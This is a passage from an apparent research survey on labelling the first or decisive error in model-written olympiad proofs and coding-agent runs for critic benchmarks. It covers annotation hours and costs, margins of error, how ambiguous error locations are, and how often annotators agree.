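An evaluator working this way can mark one sentence in a long paragraph without anyone dividing the proof into steps first. The error type also helps a reader see which errors a model tends to make. But the team describes the locations as approximate, and scoring a critic on them would require a rule for how much its marked passage must overlap with the evaluator's. A missing case is also hard to mark, as it is with numbered steps, because there is no text to point to. Mahdavi and colleagues did not have to settle these questions because they tested models only on the overall grade each model gave a solution.

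That grade runs from 1 to 4. The team rejected the usual olympiad scale of 0 to 7 because evaluators were more likely to use it inconsistently and it would have taken considerably more effort.

The sample has two limitations. All the problems were public before January 2025, which Ma and colleagues give as Gemini 2.5 Pro's training cutoff, so the model may have seen official solutions to some of them. One model also wrote every proof, so a critic could do well by learning that model's habits. Both limitations matter less for studying how graders give partial credit, which was the aim here, than for ranking critics.

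### The hours and the money

At 90 minutes to label and 63 minutes to review, a response in Hard2Verify took 153 minutes:

200 responses × 153 minutes = 30,600 minutes = 510 hours

This is about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. The 63 minutes must cover all three reviews, because 63 minutes per review would total 930 hours, far above the "over 500" that Pandit and colleagues report. The calculation leaves out the time they spent writing the guide, running the pilot and spot-checking.

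Reviewing took 70% as long as labelling, a higher share than in some other kinds of annotation. The annotators of *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents that help to answer expert-level questions, needed 10 minutes to annotate a question and 4 to validate it. A reviewer of a proof has to follow most of the argument again before agreeing that a step is sound.

Pandit and colleagues do not say what the work cost. Ma and colleagues say that they paid their experts fairly but give no figure, and Kong and colleagues give neither hours nor pay. Published rates from other fields are low:

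- The base rate for *MRMR* was $7 an hour, for annotators working in their own academic subject.
- In *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice, two reviewers with master's degrees in law received $15 an hour.
- *ORCA* (2026), which tests the translation of data-science code, records $24 an hour for people with 5 to 10 years of experience.

At these rates, 510 hours would cost about $3,600, $7,700 and $12,200. Mathematicians who can check an olympiad proof probably charge more, and a supplier adds its own fees. At an illustrative $25 to $100 an hour, annotating all of Hard2Verify would cost $12,750 to $51,000, or $64 to $255 a response and $7 to $27 a step.

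Sometimes annotators receive no extra pay because they belong to the research team, as with the five annotators of *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, who had doctoral-level backgrounds. Their employers still paid for their time. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) shows how to estimate that cost. It prices the time of its 12 annotators, who were academics and students, at about 6,300 euros, using the German Research Foundation's standard staff rates. If the hours it lists are totals for each grade of staff, they add up to about 160, which gives a rate of 39 euros an hour. At that rate, Hard2Verify would have cost about 20,000 euros.

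### How precise the scores are

A benchmark with 200 responses and 1,860 labelled steps is too small to measure a critic's acceptance rate well, because few of the responses are valid.

The published scores imply that only 42 of the 200 responses, or 21%, have no wrong step. GPT-5 accepted 85.71% of the valid responses and rejected 93.67% of the flawed ones, which fits 36 of 42 and 148 of 158. The other prompted critics' rates fit the same totals. Few responses are valid partly because the problems are hard and partly because the rules are strict, since a single unjustified claim makes a response flawed.

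If a critic accepts a share p of n valid responses, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 36 of 42, p is 0.857 and the margin is about 11 percentage points. The formula is rough for so few cases, but a more careful method gives a similar range, from 72% to 93%. For 148 of 158, the margin is about 4 points. With only 42 valid responses, each one changes the acceptance rate by 2.4 points, so a critic that accepted two fewer would appear almost 5 points worse.

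Some of the published scores depend on even fewer cases. Process reward models need a threshold below which a step counts as wrong, and Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the responses to set it. The rates they report for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B are consistent with a set of 18 valid and 82 flawed responses, which suggests that they scored it on the remaining 100. Its 55.56% acceptance rate for valid responses would then be 10 of 18, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

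Halving a margin requires four times as many cases, so bringing one from 11 points to about 5 takes 168 valid responses instead of 42. If 21% of new responses are valid, annotators would have to label 600 more to find the additional 126, which would take another 1,530 hours. At the illustrative rates above, that would cost between $38,000 and $153,000.

The true margins of error are likely to be wider than the formula gives, because it assumes that the cases are independent. Scoring each step separately provides more cases, and GPT-5 accepted 94.35% of the 1,080 correct steps, with a calculated margin of only 1.4 points. But steps in the same proof are not independent. A critic that misapplies a definition in step 1 may reject every later step that uses it. The 200 responses are not fully independent either, because they answer only 80 problems, and a critic that misinterprets a problem may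 misjudge all the proofs of it.

### Getting more valid proofs for the same hours

The easiest improvement is to include a larger share of valid responses. If half of the 200 responses had been valid, the same 510 hours would have given a margin of error of about 7 points on GPT-5's acceptance rate instead of 11. The margin on its detection rate would have grown only from about 4 points to 5.

Proofs have to be labelled before anyone knows whether they are valid, so the labelling time per valid proof depends heavily on which model wrote them. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 responses were entirely correct. At the average pace, labelling and reviewing those 72 took 184 hours, or 46 hours per valid proof. The other two models produced 38 valid proofs in 128 responses, or one every 8.6 hours. Collecting the 126 additional valid proofs from only those two models would take about 424 new responses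 and 1,080 hours, 450 hours less than with the same mix of all three. Valid proofs are easier to collect from the stronger models that have appeared since, but those models' remaining errors may take longer to find.

Dekoninck and colleagues adjusted the problems instead, aiming for models to solve about half. They added more problems from international contests when the models were solving about 65% of the national ones. The finished collection is well balanced, with 43% of its proofs correct, but its difficulty is tuned to the models of mid-2025. A team that repeated the procedure with current models would end up with harder problems.

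### Cheaper kinds of label

Running a critic model costs far less than paying an expert. Dekoninck and colleagues spent $118 to have GPT-5 judge 292 proofs, or about 40 cents each. Most attempts to save money therefore involve giving part of the work to a model or asking the expert to do less.

**Whole-proof marks.** Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, about 10% of them twice. Even working full time, at 40 hours a week, they would have averaged only 22 minutes per verdict, compared with 153 minutes per response in Hard2Verify. The next table compares ways of spending 510 hours, assuming a critic accepts 86% of valid proofs.

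| Design | Proofs | Valid proofs | Margin on acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify as built | 200 | 42 | 11 points |
| The same without reviews | 340 | 71 | 8 points |
| With reviews, but half the proofs valid | 200 | 100 | 7 points |
| One verdict per proof in 22 minutes, 43% valid | about 1,370 | about 590 | 3 points |

The last design is by far the most precise, but it cannot show whether a critic found the real error or objected to something harmless. In Kong and colleagues' tests, detection rates fell by an average of 12.3 points when a critic also had to identify the right error for the right reason. A whole-proof verdict also tends to be more lenient. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which omissions were acceptable, but Hard2Verify would count some of those as wrong steps. The judges could also abstain if a proof was too complex or convoluted. This is sensible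 when time is short, but it removes some of the proofs that are hardest to check.

A team could combine the two kinds of label by having experts give every proof a quick verdict and then locate errors only in the flawed ones. This would save little work in a collection like Hard2Verify, where 79% of the proofs are flawed, but in a balanced collection experts could skip the slower step for about half the proofs, provided that the quick verdicts followed the same strict rules.

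In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 expert annotations of solutions to school and undergraduate problems. At the pace of Hard2Verify, this would have taken about 102,000 hours. They reduced the work partly by having DeepSeek-V3 summarise each solution before an expert saw it, keeping the steps that led to the result and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned attempts. This makes labelling faster, but the labels then describe the summary rather than the original solution. If the summariser omits or corrects a faulty step, the expert will approve reasoning that the original model never wrote. The labels also cannot be used to test whether a critic copes with the repetition and abandoned attempts in the original text.

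**Labelling only uncertain cases.** Wu and colleagues also used their critic to select which solutions the experts would see. They ran it several times on each solution, and each run returned the position of the first error, or −1 if it found none. They then calculated the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If eight runs return −1 three times, 4 three times and 6 twice, the share is 3/8. Solutions with a share below a threshold went to the experts. This method is more sensitive than checking only whether the runs agree that there is an error, because runs that all find an error but in different places also count as uncertain.

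The team added a small proportion of cases in which the critic was consistent, to guard against overconfidence. A random sample of such cases can also help estimate scores for the whole set. Suppose a critic is uncertain about 300 of 1,000 proofs. Experts label all 300, plus 70 chosen at random from the other 700. By counting each of the 70 as ten proofs, the team can estimate scores for all 1,000 with about 940 hours of labelling instead of 2,550. One error among the 70 also counts as ten, so the estimate is least precise for the errors that the screening critic misses with confidence, but without the sample nobody could estimate their number at all.

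**Labelling only disputed steps.** A team could go further and have two critics label every step, sending experts only the steps on which they disagree. Any wrong step that both critics accepted would then enter the benchmark as correct. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted 166 of the 780 wrong steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 167. If their mistakes were independent, they would both accept about 36 of the 780. If they missed largely the same steps, the number could approach 166. Some overlap beyond chance is likely, because both critics had their lowest detection rates on proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

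The saving would also be smaller than it looks, because an expert who receives only step 7 still has to read steps 0 to 6 to know what step 7 may assume. The remaining label errors would favour the critics that helped make the labels. A new critic that found one of the 36 would lose credit for a false alarm, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain credit for missing it.

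## Labelling the first error in a program

A failing test shows that a program contains an error, but not where the error is. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) points out that tests often reduce a whole program to one pass or fail, although the cause of a failure may be a single branch condition, library call or missing import. Someone still has to find that cause to label the first error. Its location can be ambiguous even in six lines of code, because a programmer can often fix the same failure in several places.

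### What counts as a step

In a short function, the natural step is a line, since an annotator can work out what each variable should hold after it runs. In a longer program, a block such as a loop or a whole function may be more practical. If a model writes a plan in words before the code, the steps can be stages of that plan, such as "sort the list, then compare neighbours".

Coding agents need another unit. These are models that work on a software project over many turns, using tools to search files, edit them and run commands. A step is usually one turn, made up of the model's reasoning, its action and the resulting output, but researchers count turns differently. For Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports an average of 5.2 steps per run, while *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.2. A critic that places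 an error within three steps of its true position may therefore be close or far off, depending on how the run was divided.

Some researchers label the stage of the work that failed instead. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model judge identifies the earliest stage at which a run failed: finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the change or verifying it. With the smaller of two Nemotron-3 models, 56.3% of the unresolved runs failed at finding the file. With the larger one, most of the unresolved runs failed at writing the change, after finding the right lines. Stage labels show which ability to improve, but they do not identify the decision that went wrong.

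### One function with several defensible labels

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest sum of any subarray, meaning a run of consecutive numbers in a list. The subarray must contain at least one number. The model writes:

```
0   best = 0
1   cur = 0
2   for x in numbers:
3       cur = max(cur + x, 0)
4       best = max(best, cur)
5   return best
```

`cur` should hold the largest sum of a subarray ending at the current number, and `best` the largest sum found so far. The function correctly returns 4 on [2, −1, 3], but it returns 0 on [−3, −1], where the answer is −1.

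| After reading | `cur` is | `cur` should be | `best` is | `best` should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The first value that contradicts the specification comes from line 3, which sets `cur` to 0 when the only subarray so far has a sum of −3. But correcting line 3 alone, to `cur = max(cur + x, x)`, does not help, because `best` still starts at 0 and line 4 never lowers it. Changing only the starting value of `best` does not help either. Line 3 keeps `cur` at 0 or above, and line 4 then raises `best` to at least 0. Repairing these lines requires changing both, for example by correcting line 3 as above and starting `best` at minus infinity.

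The programmer could also fix the program by leaving all six lines alone and adding a special case at the top that returns the largest number if every number is negative. Another option is to change only line 5, so that it returns the largest number in the list whenever `best` is 0. This works because `best` stays at 0 only if the list has no positive number.

| What the label marks | Label |
|---|---|
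| The first line that a repair of the original method changes | 0 |
| The first line to compute a wrong value on the failing input | 3 |
| The only existing line that a one-line repair changes | 5 |
| The place where a special case is missing | No existing line |
| Any error, if the task allows empty subarrays | −1 |

In the last row, 0 is the correct answer for [−3, −1] because an empty subarray has a sum of 0. One sentence in the task description removes the error without any change to the code. Step 0 of the n³ − n proof was false whatever the reader thought of the rest, but a line such as `best = 0` is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. An annotator can judge it only against what the program is supposed to do.

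Software engineers have long used tests to find the lines that cause a failure, which is called fault localisation. The spectrum-based method ranks lines by how much more often failing tests execute them than passing tests do. It cannot help here, because every non-empty list makes the function execute all six lines. A test suite may also miss the failure. If a tester fills lists with ten random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, only one list in 1,024 will be entirely negative.

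### Labels from running the code

Running a program gives exact labels for reasoning about what the program does. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) trains models to predict a program's intermediate values. To check each prediction, it adds commands to the program that record the real values, then runs it in a Python interpreter. These labels are correct by construction, whereas GPT-4o judged the same kind of step with 72.6% accuracy. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), three annotators marked the statement at which a model's account of an execution first differed from the program's real behaviour.

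Such labels do not show whether the program is right. A step that gives `cur` as 0 after the subarray function reads −3 correctly describes what the function does, so it is labelled correct even though the function is wrong.

Crashes and compiler messages are also easy to record. For *PyMETA* (2026), 15 annotators ran students' Python programs, noted the first error, and repeated this until no explicit compile-time or runtime errors remained. This works well for a misspelt variable or an invalid operation, but it would record nothing for the subarray function, which never crashes.

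Researchers can also adapt the sampled labels used for maths by using tests instead of the known answer. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) cross-checks such labels with several models. As in maths, a strong model can recover from a bad step. For example, it could continue from `best = 0` and add the special case at the end, so the sampled label would mark line 0 as good.

### Labels from bug fixes

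Software projects record their changes in a history of commits. A commit that fixes a bug shows which lines a developer changed, so a benchmark builder can treat those lines, or the files that contain them, as the location of the error without extra work. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, draws on this history. Wang and colleagues count 2,294 problems in it, taken from real issues in 12 Python projects.

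*RepoLaunch* (2026) uses reference fixes to classify failed runs. It counts a run as a failure to find the right files if the agent did not view every file that the reference fix edits, and GPT-5.2 assigned the categories. The rule is easy to apply, but it is valid only if every good solution involves the same files. It would also be hard to turn into a first-error label, because files have no natural order and the fixes in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, change an average of 4.1 files.

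In the subarray example, one developer might fix the bug by adding the special case, in a commit that adds a line and alters none. Another might rewrite lines 0 and 3, which would give a benchmark builder a different label for the same faulty code.

Seeing a reference fix can also affect a critic's diagnosis. Wang and colleagues tested six methods of finding the decisive error in 102 failed agent runs, with and without the fix. The fix helped all four methods that worked through the run without a focusing mechanism. The best of these found the error in 38.2% of runs with the fix, up from 30.4% without it. The team's own method, TrajAudit, fell from 52.0% to 49.0%. They suggest that the fix drew the model's attention to the changed code and away from earlier planning mistakes, but the fall was only three runs.

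### Planted bugs

A researcher who inserts a bug into working code knows exactly where it is. The label is also less ambiguous than for most natural errors, because undoing the change is an obvious repair. In a correct subarray function, for example, `best` starts at minus infinity and `cur` updates properly. Changing the start of `best` to 0 makes the function fail on lists of only negative numbers, and restoring line 0 fixes it. The model's original function, by contrast, contained the same assumption in two places.

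*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), an early test of trained critics, used inserted bugs to compare human contractors with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The contractors had considerable Python experience but sometimes lacked knowledge of the code's subject, and McAleese and colleagues caution that the contractors do not represent the best human performance. The result still shows an advantage of inserting bugs. If the contractors had written the labels, many bugs would have gone unrecorded, and the critics would have received no credit for finding them.

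Inserting a bug does not guarantee a correct label. For the Python650 part of *FindTheFlaws* (2025), GPT-4 inserted subtle bugs into the solutions to half of a set of competition problems, and the other half kept human-written solutions labelled correct. Two independent programmers checked each solution. On 32 of the 648 problems, about 5%, they either disagreed with each other or agreed that the original label was wrong. A label may be wrong, for example, because the edit didn't change the program's behaviour or because a supposedly correct solution already had a bug. *FindTheFlaws* also excludes two problems whose output depended on which Python interpreter ran the code.

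Planted bugs also reflect the habits of whoever inserts them. A person who is asked to insert a subtle bug might change a boundary or a comparison in otherwise correct code. A model that misunderstands a task can write a whole program based on that misunderstanding, and a critic that is good at spotting changed comparisons may miss the error.

### Expert diagnosis of competition programs

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had programming olympiad medallists examine failed submissions line by line to find out which errors models make naturally. They compared 125 submissions from o3-mini with 125 from human contestants of similar rating, and recorded why each had failed. They mainly distinguished errors of idea, such as a wrong algorithm, from errors of implementation, where a sound method was coded badly.

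O3-mini made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. Only the humans made errors in initialising variables or formatting input and output. O3-mini also had 45 more submissions that failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem. This last difference is weak evidence about reasoning, because the humans could run their code before submitting it and o3-mini could not, though current agents usually can.

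An error's category can be unclear because an expert who sees only the code has to guess what the author intended. In the subarray function, the author may have known that the subarray had to contain a number but chosen the wrong starting value, which would be an initialisation error. Or the author may have thought an empty subarray was allowed, which would be an error of idea. The 0 in line 3 favours the second explanation, since someone who believed that would start from 0. The published comparison also counts kinds of error rather than their positions, so it can describe a model's weaknesses but cannot test whether a critic finds the right line.

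Later studies of agents that could run commands also found that faulty judgement was more common than faulty execution. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They attributed 57.9% of the errors that decided the outcome to ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information. Only 8.8% were failures to carry out a reasonable strategy.

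### Reasoning written before the code

When the model's reasoning is available, annotators can look for the error there instead of inferring it from the program. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, the benchmark MR-Ben extended first-error labels from maths to code and other fields in 2024. Other researchers judge the reasoning as a whole. For *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), 21 annotators rated the efficiency, logical consistency and completeness of six models' reasoning on 100 programming tasks.

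Test results are an imperfect guide to the quality of this reasoning. In *ReCode* (2025), Fan, Zhang and colleagues found cases where the reasoning was sound but the code failed for a minor reason, such as a missing import. The label for the reasoning should then be −1 (no error), although the program is wrong. They also found flawed reasoning followed by code that happened to pass, so the tests did not reveal the error.

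The team therefore checked both whether the reasoning was sound and whether the code followed it. GPT-4o filtered the examples, and two authors judged the rest. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This produced 219 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning about the same problem. A critic only has to pick the sound one, so guessing scores 50%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.9% and GPT-4-Turbo 63.7%.

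Fan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on reasoning that a model had deliberately improved or damaged. Its score on the pairs rose from 53.8% to 62.6%. Training on planted flaws therefore seems to help with natural ones, though with 219 pairs the margin of error on each score is more than 6 points.

### The decisive error in an agent's run

Most coding agents make mistakes and correct them, so the first error in a run may have nothing to do with why the run failed. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Researchers therefore usually label the earliest decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, defines a step as decisive if correcting it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success.

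Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A perfect replacement for the first step could contain a complete plan for the solution, which would make the first step decisive in almost every run. Annotators avoid this by also requiring the step to contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues add that an agent weighing several hypotheses, some of them wrong, makes an error only when it settles on a flawed one.

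The definition can also be too narrow when a failure has two causes. Suppose an agent writes `best = 0` in one edit and the faulty update of `cur` in another. If annotators correct only one edit and the agent repeats the other, the function still fails, so neither edit counts as decisive.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, a label could reasonably mark any of several steps. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without any message, and the agent assumed that it had worked. By step 6, it was committed to building the site in the wrong directory. It kept writing pages until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository and got an error message that it was not in one.

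The team recorded all three points: the decisive error (step 2), the point after which the agent never recovered (step 6) and the first visible sign of trouble (step 23). Across the failed runs, the medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16, so an annotator who relied on error messages would often mark a step well after the cause. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead labels the point at which failure becomes inevitable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the origin, which is the earliest step at which the work departed from a correct state in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step.

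*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives annotators a procedure for finding the cause of a failure. Annotators start from the failing test, identify the step that produced the failure, and ask which earlier decision led to that step. They keep tracing back in this way until they reach a step with no error before it. In the website case, they would trace the message at step 23 to the pages in the wrong directory, and then to the failed command at step 2.

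### How well annotators agree

Wang and colleagues got fairly consistent labels by filtering the runs. They began with 500 and removed 88 with ambiguous task descriptions, then 48 in which the tests checked something the description never mentioned. Finally, they removed 262 with more than one failing test, because several failures might have several causes. Two annotators labelled the remaining 102 runs, a set called RootSE, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78.

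The team also checked some of the labels by experiment. In 30 randomly chosen runs, annotators replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs then succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though the team acknowledges that it does not show each was the only cause. A comparison would make the evidence more convincing, because an agent might also succeed if it tried again from the same point, or if someone who understood the failure corrected a different step.

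Longer and less selected runs are harder to label. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 110 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, and kept the 86 on which at least two chose the same step. These runs average about 120 steps. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the 86 runs, which implies that all three agreed on about half of them. Including the 24 discarded runs, on which no two annotators agreed, lowers pairwise agreement to about 52%.

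Zhang and colleagues found even less agreement in LongRCA Bench, a set of 1,140 failed runs, of which 170 are coding or terminal tasks. Across all the tasks, two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% they were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and excluded 60 of the original 1,200 runs because they could not support the labels.

| Authors | Coding runs | Agreement on the step | Best score for locating it |
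|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 102 | Kappa 0.78 | 55.9% exact |
| Qi and colleagues | 86 | Kappa 0.67, after discarding 24 runs | 24.4% exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 128 from SWE-bench Pro, 42 from Terminal Bench 2 | 40.3% of pairs, all tasks | 38.3% and 26.2% exact |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,300 | Kappa 0.73, on a 15% sample | F1 of 48.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94, across several labels | Not tested |

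The two annotators in Zhao and colleagues' study may have agreed so often partly because they both reviewed the same draft labels, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for each run. Qi and colleagues' annotators also saw suggestions from three models. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators only factual summaries of each run, so their lower figure may be closer to how often people agree independently. However, their runs were also very long, which may have reduced agreement.

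### The time it takes

For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators recorded every error in a run rather than only the decisive one. A coding run took 40 minutes to label, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about 120 minutes, not far below the 153 minutes per proof for Hard2Verify. The 30 coding runs the team reviewed contained 444 recorded model and tool calls, so labelling and checking took about 8 minutes per call, half the time per step in Hard2Verify.

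*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts 239 recorded errors in TRAIL's 31 coding runs, only 26 of them with a high impact. Marking a single step takes less time than marking every error. The three Who&When annotators spent a combined 84.3 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. However, those runs were much shorter than most coding runs, and the annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

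*MAADBench* (2026) prices annotation at $20 an hour, or about $38 per run for TRAIL and $9 for Who&When. Each item in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which covers programming among other subjects, cost about $15 to annotate.

These figures help explain why Zhao and colleagues used a model to draft their labels. Their successful and failed runs together contain more than 63,000 steps. At TRAIL's pace, labelling and checking them would have taken about 8,500 hours.

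### How critics score on agent runs

A critic's score depends heavily on what it receives besides the run. On RootSE, critics also get the failing test's code and error message. TrajAudit first uses these to guess which part of the work went wrong, then reads a shortened version of the run and reopens the omitted parts as needed. It found the exact step in 52.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 55.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the initial guess, the Claude version dropped to 34.3%.

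On the 86 longer runs, Qi and colleagues told critics only that the run had failed. When asked directly, seven models found the exact step between 7% and 17% of the time. The team's method reached 24.4%. It looks for conflicts it can support with quotations from the run, sets aside errors the agent later fixed, and chooses among the rest.

Three of the seven models had also suggested labels to the annotators, and for that task they received the full specification and the details of the failing tests.

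| Model | Matched the final label with test details | Matched it without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4% | 17.4% |

Some of this difference may come from annotators adopting the models' suggestions. But the difference is consistent with the TrajAudit result, and both suggest that a failing test helps a critic both detect an error and locate it.

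Disagreement between annotators also makes low scores harder to interpret. On the SWE-bench Pro part of LongRCA Bench, a model that read the whole log at once found the labelled step in 1.6% of runs, which is poor. Zhang and colleagues' best method found it in 38.3%. A second annotator might not have done much better, since annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs across the whole data set.

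RootSE, LongRCA Bench and Qi and colleagues' study are also limited by containing only failed runs, so the correct label is never −1. A critic is therefore not penalized for finding a decisive error in every run, and nobody can calculate its acceptance rate or balanced F1. Li and colleagues' F1 cannot replace either measure, because it is ordinary F1 calculated over the erroneous steps.

Zhao and colleagues did include successful runs when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor. The model read the beginning of each run and judged whether the agent could still recover. It raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early portions of successful runs, but it missed most failures, catching 18.2% when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements.

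Another way to test a critic is to see whether its advice helps. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to comment on an agent's work every few steps, which raised the share of tasks solved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points across six agents. This test needs no error labels, and a critic can do well by giving useful advice even if it names the wrong step. Locating errors more accurately may not improve the outcome much. Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failures and let it try again. Its success rate on 100 coding tasks rose from 72% to 81% with feedback from their method, and to 80% with feedback from a simple request for a diagnosis.

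### Where tests help annotators and where they do not

Code's main advantage is that annotators can test a diagnosis. Someone who thinks line 0 is the only problem in the subarray function can change it, run the function on [−3, −1] and see within a minute that it still returns 0. The author of a proof in ordinary language can also rewrite a step, but an expert must then reread the argument to check the repair.

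This advantage depends on the tests. If they do not include a list of negative numbers, the subarray function passes and nobody has a reason to look for an error. Fan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model's code for recognising perfect squares did not account for negative numbers. The code passed the basic tests and failed only on an extended set.

Unstated requirements cause the opposite problem, because a test can fail code that does everything the task description asks. Wang and colleagues found such tests in 48 of the 412 runs with clear descriptions that they examined. In these runs, an annotator who follows the tests would mark an error that one who follows the description would not. Critics also need the requirements. Among failures where an agent had ignored a stated requirement, Zhao and colleagues' monitor caught 3% when given only the task name and 22% once it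 had the requirements.

Security flaws often pass ordinary tests. For example, a function might find a customer's record by inserting the name a user types into a database command. It works for every normal name, but an attacker could type part of a command instead and read other people's records. Someone has to think of this attack before they can write a test for it. Even with such a test, reviewers could place the error at either the line that accepts the text unchecked or the line that inserts it into the command.

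A design flaw may not make a program fail on any input. An agent that copies 50 lines of code instead of calling an existing function can produce a program that works correctly but is harder to maintain. Whether that counts as an error depends on the project's standards, much as the seriousness of a gap in a proof depends on the reader's standards. Benchmark builders who collect only runs that failed tests will miss such programs.

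## Checking whether the labels are right

There is no answer key to show when an expert has mislabelled a proof, so benchmark builders need other checks. They can have two people label the same proof independently, ask a third to settle disagreements (adjudication), or let annotators abstain. They can also mix in proofs whose errors they already know, or recheck proofs where strong critics dispute the label. Most of the published evidence comes from double labelling.

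### Agreement on the whole proof

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of the proofs, and the judges gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. To estimate how often a single judge is wrong, the team assumed that judges err independently, each with probability p. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%.

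Judges could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, so the 90.4% agreement rate covers only proofs that both were willing to grade. They marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain but disagreed on almost 10%, so most disagreements probably concerned proofs that seemed clear to both judges. Letting annotators express doubt keeps some guesses out of the labels, but it doesn't reveal most mistakes.

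Agreement is harder to interpret when experts give marks from 0 to 7. Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their proofs to more than one expert. The marks were within one point 87.5% of the time, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade them. The experts gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so marks of 7 and 3 count sixteen times as much as marks of 7 and 6.

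For testing critics, though, the difference between 7 and 6 may matter most, because it separates a complete proof from one with a defect. Graders can usually agree within one point and still often disagree about whether a proof is valid. In a second check by Ospanov and colleagues, on 50 proofs in which a model had planted errors, two experts were always within one point but gave the same mark only 51% of the time. Merging marks into broader classes does not necessarily help. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,000 expert-graded solutions into four classes to reduce noise, but keeps 7 ("correct") and 6 ("almost") separate.

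### Agreement on the step

These agreement figures compare only verdicts or marks, so they do not measure whether experts agree on where a proof fails. Pandit and colleagues collected step labels for Hard2Verify but give no agreement rate for steps or for whole proofs. Kong and colleagues report 96.7% agreement between experts and a model that compares critics' answers with the expert labels. That figure does not measure how often two experts would label the same proof alike.

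The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), in which two qualified mathematicians independently labelled 180 model-written solutions to university textbook problems. They agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time (kappa 0.77). When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step in only 52.8% of cases and were within one step of each other in 76.9%. The mathematicians had a reference solution, and many steps may have been whole paragraphs because the team split unnumbered solutions at blank lines.

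If each flawed solution has one correct label, two annotators who name different steps cannot both be right. Even if the annotators were right every time they agreed, one picked at random would be right in at most 52.8% + 47.2%/2 = 76.4% of these cases. A perfect critic scored against one annotator's labels could therefore get credit for only about three-quarters of the errors. Adjudication could raise this limit, but Fang and colleagues send only conflicting verdicts, low-confidence labels and unjudgeable cases to a third expert. Their protocol does not require one when two annotators agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where the error is.

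For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three annotators label each solution. If the three did not all agree on the step, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth until three agreed. The table gives the share of solutions on which the first three agreed.

| Problem collection | Flawed solutions | Solutions with no error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
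| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

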